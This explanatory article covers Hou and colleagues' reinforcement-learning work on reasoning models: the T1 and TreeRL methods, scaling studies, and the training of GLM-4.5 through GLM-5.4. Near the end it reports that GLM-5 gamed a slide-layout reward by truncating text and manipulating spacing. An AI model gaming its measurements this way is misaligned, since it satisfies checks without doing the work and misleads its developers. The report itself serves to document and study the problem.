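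The same experiments are the best evidence that the kind of reward matters. On tasks where a program checked the answer, for instance by running code, test scores rose throughout training. Where a reward model compared answers with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. Where the reward model had no known solution to compare against, scores began to fall after about step 2,100. Hou's study used a learned reward model even for mathematics and code, so its results do not show that reinforcement learning with program-checked answers would level off as early.

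With checked answers, progress can be predictable, though it still has a limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on training, mostly on mathematics. They described the share of problems solved, R, as a function of computing power, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

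R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power that gives half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, using twice C_mid gives 80% of the gain, and using three times C_mid gives 90%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the score at 100,000 GPU-hours.

Factors other than the reward also affected the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling in one set-up rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This makes it more likely that Hou's plateau came partly from the training method. Forecasts from such curves also have a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found these forecasts highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing power already used, but less reliable in coding and planning.

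Later results on model size differ more sharply from Hou's. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a much higher performance ceiling and beat their 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured the *proportional* fall in errors, which accounts for larger models' higher starting scores. Larger models cut their errors faster as computing power grew, although the advantage of extra size diminished beyond 32 billion parameters. Training on mathematics barely helped with code and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

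The difference in rewards is a likely reason for the disagreement with Hou's study, but the models and measures differed too. No one has tested this by training the same range of models with both kinds of reward.

Hou's advice to sample about four or eight answers per prompt also depends on the setting. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used checked answers and varied the number of answers per prompt and the number of updates. The best number of answers per prompt rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model already solved 30–60% of the time, 512 answers worked best at the largest budgets. Khatri and colleagues, however, found little difference between 8 and 32 answers per prompt when they kept the total number of answers per update the same.

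On hard problems, sampling more answers makes it more likely that the model will produce a correct one to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, four attempts have about a 4% chance of including a correct answer, and 64 have a 47% chance. Hou's next major project, T1, sampled 64 answers per prompt.

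## How did Hou use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning?

In January 2025, Hou, Lv and colleagues released *T1*, which brought much larger gains than the team's earlier study of RLHF. They wanted to train open models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did, without copying the reasoning of an o1-style model. They applied the method to GLM-4-9B and to two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

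### How T1 works

The T1 team wanted worked solutions that included wrong turns and checks, which most worked solutions leave out. Several language models attempted each of about 12,000 mathematics problems, and the team marked the attempts against the known answers. A language model then explained what had gone wrong in each failed attempt and verified each successful one. A model merged the attempts and comments on each problem into one continuous line of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these texts trained the policy model to test an idea, drop it and try another.

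The team used 30,000 other problems for reinforcement learning. To choose them, it generated 16 answers to each candidate problem and kept the problems for which one to four answers were correct, a success rate above zero but below 30%. During training, the policy model generated 64 answers to each problem, and each update used 32 problems, or 2,048 answers.

In the paper's main text, the reward can come from either a reward model or a check of whether the answer is correct. The appendix shows that the team used the check, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Hou and colleagues noted that many researchers prefer a trained reward model because it is easier to optimise against, but they found that rewarding correctness worked well for reasoning and reduced reward hacking.

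T1 then compares each answer's reward, r_i, with the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. With K answers, the formula is:

adjusted reward = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

Here is how it works with four answers to a hard problem and four to an easy one.

| Answer | Hard problem: reward | Adjusted | Easy problem: reward | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.33 |
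| B | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | +0.33 |
| C | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | +0.33 |
| D | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −1.00 |

A rare success earns more credit than a common one. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

Three further parts of the method encourage the model to explore without letting it fall apart:

- **An entropy bonus.** Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A 50–50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 choice has 0.06. T1 adds a small reward for higher entropy, which discourages the model from settling on one way of writing.
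- **A looser KL penalty.** ChatGLM's penalty measured drift from a fixed SFT model. T1's reference model follows the policy model slowly, as a running average of its parameters. T1 also subtracts the average drift of the other answers, so an answer loses reward only if it has drifted more than they have.
- **A penalty for bad text.** Repetitive, overlong, garbled or mixed-language answers score −1, which is worse than a wrong answer.

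The penalty proved necessary. In a test on the 14B model without it, 16.3% of answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, exceeded the length limit by step 120, and accuracy was 76.4%. With the penalty, 1.6% exceeded the limit and accuracy was 81.2%.

### What reinforcement learning added

The table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, which each model attempted 32 times. GPQA's science questions were unlike the training problems, which were almost all mathematics.

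| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 4.1 → 9.2 | 60.2 → 65.8 | 37.2 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.3 → 30.5 | 77.2 → 87.4 | 42.3 → 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.9 → 50.6 | 83.4 → 92.4 | 49.5 → 56.1 |

The 32B results were strong for early 2025. Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-preview, scored lower on AIME (50.0) and MATH500 (90.6) but higher on GPQA (58.2). OpenAI's o1-preview scored much higher on GPQA, at 72.3.

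The GLM model improved much less. Its AIME score rose from about one problem in 30 to just under three in 30. RLHF had raised a 9B GLM model's average on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA by 4.4 points in the earlier study, so T1's gains of 5.6 points on MATH500 and 0.9 on GPQA were not obviously better. The tests and the fine-tuning differed, but the comparison suggests that much of T1's success depended on the Qwen models. Hou and colleagues did not explain why the GLM model gained less. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions a model already finds occasionally, and the GLM model found fewer.

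### Why did 64 answers help?

In the RLHF study, most of the benefit of extra sampling came by the fourth answer, but T1's 14B model kept improving up to 64. Hou and colleagues reported a gain on GPQA of over 6% with 64 answers per problem and around 3% with four. Both settings used the same number of problems, so generating 64 answers for each took at least 16 times as much computing power as generating four. More sampling helped, but the test doesn't show that it was the best use of the extra computing power.

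The variety of the answers mattered too. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 1.2 makes them 86% and 14%. The team trained the 14B model at four temperatures:

| Temperature in training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.1 | 78.2 |
| 1.1 | 29.0 | 84.6 |
| 1.2 | 29.3 | 86.4 |
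| 1.3 | 24.3 | 84.6 |

Training at a sampling temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps. The team suspected that a model that rarely sampled unlikely tokens could not stop repeating itself once it had started. A fifth run supports this idea. It kept the temperature at 1.2 but used min-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, and its AIME score was only 11.5, up from 10.3 before reinforcement learning.

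These experiments do not show why the earlier gains flattened so soon, because T1 changed the reward, the problems, the fine-tuning and most of the base models at once. For example, no run combined 64 answers with a learned reward model. The choice of hard problems is a plausible explanation, because a small sample of answers to a hard problem may all be wrong, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. A learned reward model gives different scores even to answers that are all wrong, so extra answers are less essential, and the differences in score may be noise.

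### Does longer reasoning give better answers?

The team also used T1 to study inference scaling, the improvement that comes from using more computation to answer. Earlier researchers had mostly sampled many short answers and picked one. Hou and colleagues instead took a single long answer and cut off its reasoning after 10% of its length, then 20%, and so on. They gave each fragment to the original Qwen model and had it write a final answer from that. On AIME, accuracy rose from 24% with the shortest fragments to 50% with the full reasoning.

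The SFT model and a version 30% of the way through reinforcement learning gained little from a larger token allowance. By the end of training, a larger allowance raised the score from about 30% to 50% on AIME and from 86% to 92% on the easier MATH500, so the later parts of the reasoning were helping the model answer correctly. However, the test probably exaggerates how much a model would lose by thinking briefly, because it used fragments of longer reasoning, and a model that knew it had few tokens might plan differently.

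The team also looked for the steps at which a fragment's answer changed from wrong to right. It found 108 such steps on AIME, and words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were common in these steps. Hou and colleagues took this as evidence that reflection helps the model reason.

In the paper's main worked example, T1 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The problem considers all rectangular boxes with surface area 54 and volume 23, and asks for the smallest sphere that could hold any of them. The sphere must fit the box with the longest diagonal, but T1 looked for the shortest. Assuming two equal sides, it found two candidates, 2 × 2 × 5.75 and roughly 3.9 × 3.9 × 1.5. It calculated the diagonal of only the first and labelled it the minimum. That box actually has the longest diagonal, so T1's final answer, 721, was correct. Several rounds of checking missed the error. The paper presents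 the solution as an example of careful verification, and a reward based on final answers would score it as fully correct.

### Rewards for single steps

A reward for the whole answer also gives every step the same credit, whether or not it helped. The RLHF study had trained process reward models to score steps, but a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy model changes. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores steps without a process reward model. Hou is one of the paper's four equal first authors.

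TreeRL grows its answers as trees:

1. The policy model writes six complete answers to a problem.
2. In each answer, the program finds the two tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, ignoring those near the end.
3. From each of these points, the model writes two new continuations. This makes five answers per tree and 30 in all.
4. Each step gets a value, V, which is the share of correct answers among all those that pass through it.

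A step's reward then combines two comparisons:

reward = [(V − V_all) + (V − V_parent)] / √n

V_all is the share of all 30 answers that are correct, V_parent is the value of the previous step, and n is the number of answers that include the step. Dividing by √n keeps shared steps from counting too heavily, since they appear in several answers.

Suppose 40% of all answers are correct, but in one tree 60% are. At the first fork, the original path leads to three answers, all correct, so its next step has a value of 1 and gets a reward of (0.6 + 0.4) / √3 = 0.58. A new branch at the same fork ends in a wrong answer, so it gets −0.4 − 0.6 = −1. These rewards train the model to favor the original step over the new branch. But because the values come from final answers, a mistaken step that happens to lead to a correct answer would also score well.

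Branches reuse the text before the fork, so generating 30 answers takes little more computation than generating 16 separate ones. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 36.0 on six mathematics and programming tests after supervised fine-tuning, 41.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 answers, and 44.5 after TreeRL. TreeRL beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.1 points with GLM-4-9B and by 1.3 with a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model.

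Much of the advantage seems to come from training on more answers. When the team trained on only 16 of the 30, the average fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving the comparison with the parent step out of the step rewards lowered the score by 1.3 points, and leaving out the division by √n lowered it by 1.9. The tree search took about twice as long to run, because current software for generating text is not designed for it.

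### GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

Zhipu AI applied similar ideas to its larger models, for agents as well as mathematics. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model with 355 billion parameters, released that summer, which scored 91.0% on AIME 2024. The report lists Hou as one of four "Tech Leads". *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 744 billion parameters and lists Hou as one of seven.

For GLM-4.5, the team first trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then trained a single model on their answers. The reasoning stage used GRPO without the KL penalty, which T1 had only loosened. When the average reward stopped rising, the team raised the sampling temperature as far as it could without lowering accuracy on a separate test by more than 1%. It also moved on to harder problems, which the model had failed in all of eight tries but solved at least once in 512. In an experiment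 on a smaller model, scores kept rising after this switch but levelled off when training stayed on moderately hard problems.

Agent tasks need a different arrangement because some attempts last far longer than others. Fixing a bug in a large program, for example, can take an agent many steps. If training waits for the slowest attempt, most of the chips sit idle. GLM-4.5's training already separated generating answers from updating the model for such tasks, and GLM-5's training developed the approach further. One group of chips generates attempts continuously. A second group uses them to update the model whenever enough have finished, and it sends the new parameters back to the first group at regular intervals.

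The drawback is that the model may change during an attempt, so training uses text from an outdated version. GLM-5's developers recorded the probability the model gave each token when writing it and compared this with the probability the current model gave the same token. If the ratio fell outside a set range, they left that token out of the update. They also discarded any attempt that had begun too many versions ago.

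The team trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use. Each stage could damage skills learned in the previous one, much as RLHF had made ChatGLM forget its name. The team therefore added a final stage that used saved copies of the model from earlier stages as teachers. The model wrote answers, and training made each token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the model did.

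GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 73.8% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. But on SWE-rebench, which uses recent bugs that are less likely to have been in the training data, GLM-5 solved 42.1% and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

Human preferences still played a part in training both GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. For GLM-4.5, annotators compared answers on qualities including safety and factual accuracy, and a reward model learned from their choices. The team combined the reward model's scores with fixed rules and AI feedback. For GLM-5, the team used a similar mixture and added answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on machine-written text tended to make the model's answers wordy and formulaic.

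GLM-5's developers also encountered reward hacking when they trained the model to make presentation slides, a task with no human judge. The model was rewarded for a tidy layout, and it learned to cut off text that did not fit and to manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the measurements without improving the slides. To close these loopholes, the developers changed the software that displayed and measured the slides.

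GLM-4.5 scored 89.9% on SafetyBench, a safety test with 11,435 multiple-choice questions, close to GPT-4.1's 89.7%. Its lowest score was 77.4%, on unfairness and bias. These questions test whether a model can recognise a safe choice rather than how it behaves as an agent. The GLM-5 report has no safety evaluation, but it does include results on CyberGym, which tests the ability to reproduce software vulnerabilities. GLM-5 scored 43.2%, up from 23.5% for GLM-4.7.

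### The GLM series since mid-2026

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model and improved mainly through more post-training, in which Hou specialises. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) says the training used simulated developer workstations and SAO, the method Hou, Li and colleagues presented for GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

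Later that month the company released another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, for public download, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The latest version, GLM-5.4, can also interpret images. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported on November 23 that GLM-5.4 was available through the company's subscription for programmers.
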